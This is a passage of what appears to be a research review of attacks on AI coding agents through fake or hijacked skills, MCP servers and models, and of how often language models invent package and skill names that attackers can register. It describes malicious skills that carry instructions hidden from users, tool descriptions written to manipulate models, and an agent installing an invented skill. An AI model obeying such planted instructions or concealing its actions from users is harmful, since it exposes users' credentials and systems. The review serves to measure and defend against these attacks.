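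Zenity stresses that the 1.7 million is a total across many skills, not a count of separate users. Several of the skills had counters near 300,000, as would be expected if people usually installed the whole set at once and each skill counted the same installation. In that case, the real total would be closer to 300,000 installations, including repeats and any automated ones. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

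In a press release, Zenity (2026) also mentions a malicious skill that was installed over 250,000 times and went undetected for "several months". This can't be one of the Paperclip clones, which had existed for barely a month, unless "several months" is as loose as Koi's wording about postmark-mcp. Zenity also reports hundreds of reserved but empty package names, apparently ready for later use. They resemble the suspicious but still harmless packages that Jiang and colleagues found in ordinary registries.

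### TrojanPony and the "improved" skills

On 26 November 2026 the security firm AIR Security reported a campaign it called TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing copies of popular skills for coding agents, including one called ponytail, and advertising some of them as improved versions. Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, notes that the copies contained malware but otherwise worked like the originals, which were unaffected.

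The word "improved" helped disguise the copies, because a user who noticed the different publisher and changed contents could take one for an honest fork. Five of the malicious repositories also had a combined 2,482 GitHub stars, a count the researchers suspect the attacker inflated.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that each fake skill contained the real updater of Notepad++, a popular text editor, under a new name. The updater had a valid signature, so Windows and anyone inspecting it would have identified it as an authentic file from a known developer. When it started, it loaded a second file from the same folder, as it was designed to do, but the attacker had replaced that file with a malicious one, which the updater's signature did not cover. The result was a trojan that installed further components, including one that stole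 credentials.

AIR's headline figure of 487 affected repositories covers several different things, which 凤凰网's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) breaks down:

- 413 surviving forks of the malicious skills
- 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the video game GTA VI
- 20 repositories belonging to a legitimate developer
- 3 fake AI desktop applications

Only the forks are fake skills, and they are copies of a much smaller number of originals. GitHub forks survive when the original account disappears, as the attacker's did here. Victims, curious developers or the attacker's own bots may have made them. The figure of 487 is a reliable count of places where the malware was still available on 26 November, because the repositories were public and anyone could look. It is too high as a count of attacks, and it doesn't measure victims.

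In the case of the 20 legitimate repositories, the attacker used a stolen access key to add the malware to a real developer's projects, one of which had about 3,300 stars. This compromised a genuine publisher rather than impersonating one. Impersonation can lead to this more serious kind of attack, because the fake skills were stealing credentials.

At least one of the fake skills remained on skills.sh after AIR's report. Zahn found it there on 29 November, with passing marks from three security audits.

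### When "malicious" doesn't settle the motive

In these five cases the malware left little doubt about the purpose. The purpose of an npm package called mcp-server-postgres is less clear from its entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. The official MCP server for the Postgres database has the same name with a publisher name in front. Someone registered the name without the publisher, so a person or an agent that left out the publisher would find this package instead.

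According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), the package sent the computer's name, the current folder, the operating system and some software versions to an outside server when it was installed. Its author called it a "canary" for research on name confusion, meaning a harmless package that records who installs the wrong thing. Amazon's security service Inspector, which supplied the description, still classed it as an attack because it collected the data without consent.

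The entry also includes a warning from GitHub's advisory database that any computer with the package should be considered "fully compromised" and that all its passwords and keys need replacing. This is sensible standard advice for malware, but the entry describes the package only as sending a few facts about the machine. Someone who read only the warning would imagine a much worse attack than the one described.

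Neither text can show whether the author was telling the truth, because a real researcher and a thief scouting for targets could publish the same code and give the same explanation. The entry also lists no installation count or victims. It does establish that two versions of the package existed and sent this data without asking, which is enough reason for a registry to remove it.

Tschacher's 2016 packages did much the same thing, and under Amazon's standard they would count as attacks too. Researchers still use the method. Aikido reports that it claimed 128 unregistered npm names from instructions in official documentation, and recorded 121,000 downloads in seven months.

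Another case from the same month is harder to excuse. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* traced at least seven lookalike packages to a security startup. The packages imitated the names of AI companies and tools such as Anthropic, OpenAI and LangChain, had about 20,000 downloads, and collected details of users' code, login and cloud accounts. The publisher's being a security company doesn't establish whether this was research or theft. Anyone who counts database entries to measure how often criminals imitate agent tools will include packages like these along with ClawHavoc.

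### Where researchers look

Case reports are good evidence that an attack worked technically, but they can't show how common such attacks are, because undetected impostors go unreported.

The known cases come from places that vendors can search. They tend to be large, and most involve behaviour that automated tools can recognise, such as contacting a strange server or reading password files. An impostor aimed at a single company, with a dozen installations and no known malware, would be much harder to spot and less interesting to announce. The same is true of one that did nothing worse than recommend its maker's products. Unit 42 found something close to that among its five skills, a financial adviser that routed its recommendations through links that paid the publisher. It's hard to say how many others exist, because scanners built to find malware have little to detect in them.

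The overall rates vary widely for similar reasons. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security firm ESET examined about 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000 as malicious, roughly one in 300. Bitdefender's early figure for OpenClaw skills was about one in six. The two firms examined different collections at different times. ESET also classed another 25,000 skills as "suspicious", and including those would raise its rate to about one in 32. Neither rate is the chance that a user who installs a skill today will get a malicious one, because that also depends on how often people install malicious skills relative to good ones.

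### What vendors gain

Nearly all of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. Koi ended its account of postmark-mcp by recommending its own product, and introduced a free scanning skill in its report on ClawHavoc. Zenity announced its findings together with a new analysis service. In its follow-up on ClawHub, Unit 42 recommends Koi's product as part of Palo Alto Networks' own range, so Unit 42 and Koi are not fully independent sources on that registry.

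In June 2026, AIR Security created a fake skill itself. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that the skill was harmless apart from collecting email addresses, and that AIR promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Like Tschacher's experiment, this shows that the attack can work, but the reach depends partly on the advertising, and the figure comes from the company that benefits from it.

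The vendors' commercial interest is not a good reason to doubt their technical findings. They published file fingerprints, dates and package names that competitors could check, and several of the affected companies backed them up. Postmark disowned the package, Hugging Face confirmed a violation, and Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip clones within hours. Commercial interest mostly affects which number goes in the headline. Zenity and HiddenLayer both explained the weaknesses of their largest figures, 1.7 million installs and 244,000 downloads, but the figures spread more easily than the explanations.

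### From downloads to victims

Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes an operation called FakeGit, with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. It reports over 14 million downloads, but according to The Hacker News (2026), that number covers files from the whole operation. Attributing the total to the 800 fake agent tools would be a mistake, since most of the downloads may have come from the other 6,800 repositories.

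Attackers also have a reason to inflate the counters, because registries rank popular items higher and users take popularity as a sign of safety. In a campaign involving code editor extensions, Koi found nearly 3 million installations across two marketplaces. It concluded that many of the installations were fake, but still believed that thousands of developers had been exposed.

Several steps usually separate a download from a stolen password. The fake Privacy Filter needed a Windows user to run a file, the ClawHavoc skills needed someone to install the helper, and most of the Paperclip clones needed an agent to open the set-up guide. Download counts therefore normally overstate the number of victims.

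Install counts can also leave out people who were affected. Postmark-mcp exposed everyone whose private information was in the forwarded emails, including customers who had never heard of MCP. One stolen key gave the TrojanPony attacker access to 20 repositories and possibly to everyone who used them. Copies of the Paperclip instructions may survive in other projects, where the skills.sh counter would not have recorded them.

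For these attacks, the closest equivalent to the reports that Tschacher's packages sent back would be the records on the attackers' own servers.

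## How many names can be confused or taken over

Surveys of whole registries can show how common a weakness is, which case reports can't. Some count names that a stranger could claim or a user could mistake for another name, and others count listings that are already malicious.

### Listings that lead to vacant accounts

Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP server listings in late June and early July 2025 from four indexes (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) and two registries that host the servers' files themselves (Smithery and npm). To choose these sources, they started from a directory of 27 MCP registries and looked for those with many servers, a complete public list and open submission.

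Li and Gao crawled every server's page on the indexes, followed its link and recorded whether the link worked. Smithery provides its list through an API. npm has no category for MCP servers, so they took all packages with the keyword "mcp" and kept those that depend on a known MCP development kit. The four indexes supplied 52,539 of the listings, and 99% of these pointed to GitHub. The total counts listings rather than distinct servers, because one project can appear in several registries, and Li and Gao found that some links led to the same repository.

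The four indexes contained 1,379 dead links. Li and Gao took the account name from each one and checked through GitHub's public interface whether the account still existed. For 212 links (15.37%) it didn't, which left the listing open to namespace reuse. For the other 1,167, the account still existed, and its owner had presumably deleted, moved or hidden the project.

They ran the same check on links that worked but forwarded visitors to a different account, which happens after a developer renames an account on GitHub. They found 304 listings whose old account name was free to register. If someone else registers that name and recreates the project, GitHub stops forwarding and visitors get the stranger's version. These listings are more dangerous than the dead ones, because a user who follows a dead link can at least see that something is wrong. In 139 cases the developer had also submitted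 the server under the new account name, so the server had both an old and a new listing.

MCP Store accounted for only 5 of the 212 deleted accounts but 155 of the 304 renamed ones. Only 0.18% of its links were dead, compared with 6.75% on mcp.so. A registry that removed dead links but treated forwarded ones as healthy would produce this pattern, although Li and Gao don't investigate the cause.

The two groups add up to 516 listings that could be taken over, or about 1% of those in the four indexes. That count could be too high, because some of the missing accounts may still have been within GitHub's 90-day waiting period. GitHub also retires the names of some heavily downloaded repositories, so a stranger might get the account name but not the project name, which Li and Gao didn't test. The count could also be too low, because their method can't detect a takeover that has already happened.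 Once a stranger has claimed the account and recreated the project, the account exists and the link works, so the listing looks normal.

A former owner may also find it hard to get a name back. GitHub gives out account names on a first-come, first-served basis, and someone who wants a taken name has to choose another or file a trademark complaint.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, also tested project names, but for skills instead of MCP servers. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They registered abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository names, without creating the repositories. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 skills led to them. The researchers have kept the account names so that nobody else can use them.

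Most of these skills had few users. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The researchers had to register accounts by hand, so they tested only repositories with at least five stars. There may be many more vacant names among less popular repositories. Skills that ClawHub distributes weren't exposed in this way because ClawHub hosts the files itself.

### Package names with different endings

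Li and Gao also looked for affix-squatting on npm. They grouped MCP packages whose names were identical except for additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server", and found 408 groups. In 80.6% of them, or about 329, the packages had different maintainers. It is unclear what the 408 includes, because Li and Gao also say they excluded groups with a single maintainer, so the share with different maintainers should have been 100%. They most likely counted the 408 before the exclusion.

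Two developers can independently write a server for the same product and add different endings to its name, so different maintainers alone don't make either package an impostor. Counting impostors would require finding out who had authority to use each name and how the other publishers presented themselves. Li and Gao didn't do that, so their figure measures how often names are ambiguous.

The researchers searched the tool descriptions in the four indexes for wording that might manipulate a model. They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them openly presented as demonstrations. Another group of five, which may include some of those 18, had descriptions that only contained instructions to use another tool. This search wouldn't have found an impostor with ordinary descriptions and malicious code.

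### When a model's name outlives its owner

Model hubs have the same weakness. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 demonstrated it on Hugging Face in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

Programs usually load a model from Hugging Face by its publisher and model name. Developers copy that name into code, tutorials and other companies' catalogues, where Hugging Face can't update it. If the publisher deletes its account, the model disappears, but the name remains in those places. Hugging Face allowed anyone to register a deleted publisher name and upload a new model at the old address.

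Saraf and Balassiano illustrate the problem with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that load the model stop working, and their developers have a reason to investigate. But suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face forwards requests to the new address, so the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers "DentalAI" and uploads a model under the old name, the forwarding ends and the unchanged programs load the stranger's model, perhaps without ever showing an error.

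Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI offered several Hugging Face models whose publishers no longer existed, and still marked them as verified. The mark meant that Google had checked that the model could run on its service, but a customer could easily think it meant the model was authentic. The researchers registered one of the vacant names, uploaded a model containing their own harmful code and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them access to the isolated environment in which the model ran. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the deployed model's environment. They removed the code after each test.

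Kaggle, Google's platform for data science, also listed several models with claimable names. On GitHub, the researchers found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to such names. They don't give an exact count or say how many projects they searched, so a rate can't be calculated. They also don't report any real attack that used the method, and none of the five best-documented cases of fake agent tools began with a reclaimed name.

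After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and preventing customers from deploying them. The scan may miss a name that a stranger claims before it runs, because the publisher then appears to exist again. Saraf and Balassiano reported no change by Microsoft or Hugging Face and wrote that the risk remained.

Strangers could claim deleted Hugging Face names in September 2025, but Hugging Face may have changed its rules since then, so it is unclear whether they still can in late 2026. Until Hugging Face confirms that it permanently retires deleted names, it is safer to assume they are still available. Holzbauer and colleagues' tests show that strangers could still claim some abandoned GitHub names in early 2026.

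### How many skills are malicious

A claimable name does no harm until someone uses it in an attack, so several groups have looked for skills that are already harmful. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index GitHub projects. A search of the skills' instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting passwords or hiding instructions from the user, left 4,287 candidates.

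They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment, with fake credentials as bait, and 762 skills did something suspicious. Two researchers independently examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157.

The true number was probably higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 more malicious skills among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that hadn't activated within the minute. The paper doesn't establish how many of these would have caused harm. If all of them were malicious, the share would be about 4% instead of 0.16%, but the evidence for the lower figure is much better.

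*MalSkills* (2026) found a similar rate in a collection of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. Its detector flagged 620, and two of the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, or about 0.27% of the collection. More than a third of the flagged skills weren't malicious, so raw alarm counts are a poor measure.

### What counts as malicious

Much higher percentages also circulate, but they often describe something else. For example, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers the same two registries as Liu and colleagues' study, a month earlier. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, it found a security vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. That is about 160 times the rate of confirmed malicious skills. However, a vulnerability can be an honest developer's mistake, while Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it showed harmful behaviour and signs of intent.

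The security firm Snyk investigated 3,984 skills. It found a security flaw in 36.8% of them and a critical one in 13.4%, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), puts the number of skills that people confirmed as malicious at 76, or 1.9%. That number is a minimum because the team didn't have time to review everything its detector had flagged, which helps explain how Koi could find 341 malicious skills on ClawHub at around the same time.

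Security tools are another source of disagreement, because a program for testing a company's defences can contain the same code as an attack. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) ran a detector on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and had people review a sample of those it flagged. Of the cases the reviewers could decide, 83% were malicious, or 89% counting openly offensive security tools. They found 82 skills that hid a harmful payload behind a legitimate-looking function, which is closest to what most people would call a malicious skill.

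The same question applies to ESET's (2026) count, made between March and May. Its examples of malicious skills include some that use Mimikatz, a password-extraction program popular with both attackers and security testers. Whether such a skill is malicious depends on what its publisher told users it would do.

Automated scanners don't settle these disagreements. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, or 31%, but all five flagged only 33, or 0.12%. The share of skills counted as flagged therefore depends heavily on how many scanners have to agree.

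The researchers then examined skills that two of the scanners had both flagged, this time together with the GitHub projects they came from. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Because the sample contained only flagged skills, this figure doesn't estimate the share of all skills that are malicious. As a check, two people reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a malicious share of up to about 15%.

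Treating a skill as innocent because it matches the surrounding project can also miss fakes. The attacker in the Paperclip case copied the entire genuine project, so the fake skills would have matched it very well. The analysis also left out ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub project to compare them with, although most of the well-known malicious skills appeared there.

### How the total and the duplicates change the share

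Estimates of the malicious share of a registry can differ even when people agree on which skills are malicious, because they may divide by different totals. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco estimate that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 20% of the registry. That implies a total of around 4,000 skills, but Koi had already examined more than 10,700 in mid-February and put the malicious share at about 8%. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub listed 18,412 skills by 9 March, and a similar number of malicious skills would be less than 5% of that total. Some of the malicious skills had probably gone by then, so dividing an old count by a new total doesn't give a user's risk on any particular day.

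The rate also depends on whether skills or repositories are counted. On skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. A repository with many skills has more chances to trigger a false alarm, so counting repositories makes the problem look worse.

Duplicates can change both the number of malicious skills and the total number of skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* started with 42,447 skills and had 31,132 after filtering and merging entries that appeared in both registries. Snyk counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under new names or authors separately. Counting copies separately makes sense for a registry that has to remove every copy, but less so for estimating the number of attackers, because one person can upload the same skill dozens of times.

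A single publisher can change which registry looks more dangerous. In Liu and colleagues' data, 0.19% of skills on skillsmp.com were malicious, compared with 0.08% on skills.rest. But one publisher published 85 of the 136 malicious skills on skillsmp.com. Without that publisher, the registry's malicious share falls to 0.07%, slightly below that of skills.rest. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 listings from the summer of 2026, found that publishers averaged 4.1 listings each on skillsmp.com and 1.7 on ClawHub. A few prolific accounts can therefore affect the per-skill rate more on skillsmp.com than on ClawHub.

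Some widely quoted counts have no total to divide by. JFrog (2026), which sells software for managing and securing packages, reported 969 malicious skills with "high-impact payloads" in a May 2026 press release. Without the number of skills examined, readers can't tell from this count whether malicious skills are common or rare. It also isn't clear what JFrog counted. In its scanner documentation, *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, JFrog separates "malicious" skills, for which there is high-confidence proof, from "suspicious" ones that might be legitimate, but doesn't say that the 969 came from this scanner.

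In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub for testing detectors. They started with skills that public reports had already named, then looked for others by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from old project histories. Because they searched where they expected to find malware, the collection can't show what share of ClawHub's skills are malicious. They also trace the figure of 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to the security firm Antiy.

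| Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Misses attacks that stay dormant for a minute |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | About 0.27% | People reviewed only what the detector flagged |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | People reviewed only some flagged skills |
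| ESET | 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.33% | Includes skills that use hacking tools |
| Guo and colleagues | No fixed total | 703 | None | Built from known cases |
| JFrog | Not given | 969 | None | Definition unclear |

In the large collections with a known total, the rate is a few malicious skills per thousand. Snyk's much smaller sample has a higher rate.

### How many of the malicious skills are impostors

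Most counts sort malicious skills by what they do, such as stealing passwords, not by whether they imitate someone. Liu and colleagues' study is an exception. It found that the publisher with 85 malicious skills used a different brand for each one, across 15 industries including finance and healthcare. The skills shared 26 lines of text in which the publisher assured users that their credentials would never leave the computer, but the instructions installed code from the attacker's server.

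Brand impersonation made up at least 54% of the confirmed malicious skills, but less than 0.1% of all the skills examined. A single publisher produced all of these brand impostors from a template. If it had imitated ten brands instead of 85, the share of malicious skills would have been about 12%. The other 72 malicious skills may also include impostors, because Liu and colleagues didn't check all of them for impersonation. At least one was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that sent the user's files to an outside server.

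In Guo and colleagues' collection, 607 of the 703 skills (86.3%) included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, often with a name resembling OpenClaw's, as in the ClawHavoc campaign. The researchers call this dependency impersonation. The false name belongs to the prerequisite, not the skill, so combining the 86.3% with Liu and colleagues' 54% would mix two kinds of deception.

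Two accounts uploaded 569 of the 703 skills (81%), and 247 skills targeted cryptocurrency, most of them from one account. The search method probably exaggerated this concentration, because the researchers looked for more skills by accounts they already knew. But Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration without starting from known attackers, so prolific publishers seem to be responsible for much of the malware that researchers find.

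ClawHub screens skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs. When Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal on their collection, it caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. A registry that relied on it would keep finding skills like those in the known campaigns, but could easily miss an impostor that asked for a user's password as part of an ordinary-looking task.

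## Tests of models that recommend packages and skills that do not exist

Slopsquatting starts with names that nobody has registered yet, so a count of registry listings can't include them. To measure how often language models invent such names, researchers send the models thousands of requests and look up every name in the answers.

### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models that write code. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The tested models generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

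The packages a piece of code needs can be hard to identify because the name in the code can differ from the name in the registry. Python programmers install "Pillow", for example, but their code imports "PIL". The researchers collected names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also prompted each model twice to list the packages the task required, once with the code it had generated and once with only the original question. They then compared the names with full lists from PyPI and npm.

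The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were of packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Spracklen and colleagues treat these rates as minimums because someone could have registered some of the invented names before the lists of real packages were made, and those names would have counted as real.

The invented mentions contained 205,474 different names, 81% of which were each invented by only one model. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Names that recur every time are much more useful to an attacker, who can expect other users to get them too.

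### The 2026 retest

In April 2026 Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, sent the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The November version of his paper, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, replaces all his earlier figures. Across 199,840 answers, the models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The best model did about as well as the best model of 2024. The large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model he tested, which invented 4.8% of the packages it mentioned.

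The comparison with 2024 is loose because Churilov took package names from install commands and from import statements in the code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. None of the tests in this section covers models released in the second half of 2026.

Earlier versions of the retest reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. Churilov had compared the names with outdated lists and counted many correct import statements as invented packages. For the November version, he checked every name against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and the rates fell by about a fifth.

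All five models invented the same 104 names, down from 127 in the earlier versions. Anyone who registered one of these names could reach users of four companies' models. But outsiders can't register all of them, because four belong to a namespace that an organisation already owns on npm. PyPI's security team also told Churilov that, under its rules, 41 of the names he had sent it were open to registration.

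At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which has replaced the packages with its own placeholders, so an attacker can't simply register those names again. The other ten packages are no longer on PyPI, and the paper doesn't establish whether their names are available.

Churilov also published his list of shared names by mistake, and it stayed public for about six months. He used the accident to test whether publication attracts squatters. Someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% in each group. The test could only have detected a rise to about 10% or more, so it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 others.

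### Invented skills

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, ran a similar test for agent skills. They sent 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations, four of which were standalone models and eight were models inside an agent. A third of the prompts came from developer forums, and the rest described popular skills and asked the model to name them. The researchers counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in the skill registries or on GitHub.

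The share of invented names ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini on its own to 62.0% for a small open model inside an agent. The skill format came out in December 2025, after most of these models had finished training, so their training data contained few examples of skills. The models tended to make a name from the requested function or reuse the name of a familiar product. About 15% of the distinct invented names matched the names of real packages on PyPI or npm.

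Eleven of the twelve configurations could search the web, and the prompts told them to verify names first. This didn't stop them from inventing names, because a search for a plausible phrase such as "text editor tool" finds many pages about text editors, none of which shows that a skill has that name. The one configuration without search, Claude Opus 4.7, had been trained on data from after the format's release, but 36.7% of its names were still invented.

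Some models also often repeated the same invented names. When Yuan and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common invented name for a prompt 7.8 times on average, while the small open models gave theirs only about twice. They calculate that an attacker who held the 500 most frequent names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations in these reruns. A real attacker would do worse, because the researchers took the names from the same prompts they used to measure coverage.

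The researchers also published a harmless skill under one of the repeated names and gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt that had produced that name. The agent recommended the name again and, when told to install it, found and installed the researchers' skill. The attack can therefore work from recommendation to installation, though the researchers chose a prompt they knew would trigger it.

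### How prompts and counting change the rate

Yuan and colleagues counted each distinct name once per configuration, however often it came up, so a rate of 62.0% means that 62% of the distinct names were invented, not 62% of the recommendations. If an agent recommended one real skill 99 times and one invented skill once, 1% of its recommendations would be invented but 50% of its distinct names. Popular real names come up repeatedly, so this method usually gives a higher figure than counting mentions. They compare their rates with the 5.2% and 21.7% for packages, but those are shares of mentions, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

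The calculation also leaves out prompts that got no recommendation. Claude Code named no skill for 90.9% of prompts, and 81 of the 234 distinct names it did give were invented, a rate of 34.6%. A user would have encountered an invented skill far less often than that rate suggests. Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4-mini's low rate mainly to the 52.5% of prompts for which it named no skill, but those prompts aren't part of the calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 named no skill slightly more often, and its rate was more than five times as high.

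The published counts are also inconsistent. The invented names listed for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338, but the paper reports only 5,669 distinct names, 410 of which came from more than one configuration. Even if all 12 configurations had produced every shared name, the total would be only 10,179. The paper doesn't explain the gap. If the 5,669 names went through stricter checks, the rates for individual configurations are too high.

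Models can rank differently when the rate of invented packages is calculated per answer instead of per mention. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention, 5.0%, but the lowest per answer, 2.2%. It refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, which lowered its rate per answer because those answers contained no packages.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. The models Churilov tested invented 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions when given Stack Overflow questions and 4.8% to 5.4% when given prompts written by a model. For skills, the average rate was higher with forum questions (43.1%) than with descriptions (29.4%). One likely reason is that every description belonged to a real skill, while many forum questions had no matching skill. The instructions used with descriptions also warned the model much more strongly against guessing, which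 may explain part of the difference.

Deliberately leading questions raise the rate further. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, wrote 300 prompts for a small Llama model and recorded how often it still named a suspect package after a retry. It did so for at most 10% of routine coding requests, but for 73% of prompts in the category of leading prompts with the highest rate. Spracklen and colleagues likewise found rates of 4% to 6% for two OpenAI models for which Lanyado had earlier reported 22% and 24%.

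### From a rate to a risk

A developer may get dozens of package suggestions in a week, so even a rate of a few per cent per mention can produce invented names often. If 20 mentions were independent, the chance of at least one invented name would be about 52% at Churilov's lowest rate of 3.6% (1 − 0.964^20), and 64% at a rate of 5.0%.

Mentions aren't independent, though. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, repeating the question adds no risk, so 20 identical mentions would still carry a risk of only 3.6%. Invented names also cluster in certain kinds of work. The same calculation gives 37% with the lowest of the four rates for Churilov's prompt sets and 67% with the highest. The risk could be much lower than any of these figures for a developer who stays with well-known libraries, and much higher for one who works with obscure ones.

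Several invented names can also appear in the same answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned about three packages for every four answers, so 20 mentions correspond to roughly 26 answers. It invented at least one name in 2.34% of answers, so the chance of at least one invented name in those 26 answers is about 46% rather than 52%. This estimate still assumes that the answers are independent.

An invented name usually leads only to an error message. In *npx Confusion*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes following the official instructions for a database tool and getting an error from npm that the package didn't exist. If someone had registered the name, he would have seen a request to confirm the installation, with nothing to distinguish malware from the genuine tool.

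Churilov's registration figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from invented names. If 3.6% of mentions are invented names, twenty mentions contain 0.72 of them on average. If 1.1% of invented names get registered within six months, the chance that the twenty mentions include a registered one is about 0.8%. The chance that they include the single name known to have received malware is about one in 3,000. These estimates are weak because they treat all invented names as equally common, and an attacker would choose the common ones. They also leave out any malware in the packages Churilov didn't open. Still, the chance of an attack during those six months was probably far lower than the 52% chance of a wrong name.

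### One invented package in 237 repositories

An invented name can outlast the conversation that produced it if someone saves the answer. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the package name react-codeshift to a single October 2025 upload of 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, which had never existed. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for updating code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

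When Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories referred to it. All of these references went back to that one upload, so the count measures how widely the error was copied, and a model only had to make it once. About 100 of the repositories were forks that kept the file in its original place, and one user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone had also translated the instructions into Japanese without noticing the mistake.

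Eriksen's package was empty and harmed nobody. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to automated mirrors and security scanners, and then between one and four a day. New packages that nobody wants usually drop to zero after the first day, so he concludes that agents were following the skills' instructions. That is plausible, but npm's download counts don't show whether a person or an agent ran the command. None of the repositories was a major project, and the daily downloads were few for a name that appeared in so many places.

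According to Aikido, a harmless package that Lanyado published under a name that a model had invented was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes how researchers from an Israeli startup scanned 8,265 files that companies had put on their websites for language models to read. They found 120 files that pointed to packages or web domains nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names, and the first machine ran their code within an hour. It isn't clear how many of the unregistered names a model had invented, since a company can also misspell a name or abandon it.

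Criminal use is much harder to establish. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that an attacker uploaded more than 700 packages in two days. The headline calls this slopsquatting, but the text says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. Showing that it was slopsquatting would require finding models that recommend those names.

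### Remedies that lower the rate

Researchers have tried several ways to stop models from inventing names. The package figures in the table below are for one older open model, DeepSeek Coder, and the skill figures are averages over four open models.

| Remedy | Recommended item | Invented before | Invented after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Package | 16.1% | 12.2% | None reported |
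| Self-review | Package | 16.1% | 13.0% | None reported |
| Fine-tuning | Package | 16.1% | 2.7% | Score on a coding test fell from 51% to 25% |
| Restricted decoding | Package | 16.1% | 0% | Answers took 13% longer |
| Retrieval | Skill | 40.8% | 3.2% | Two of the four models found the right skill less often |
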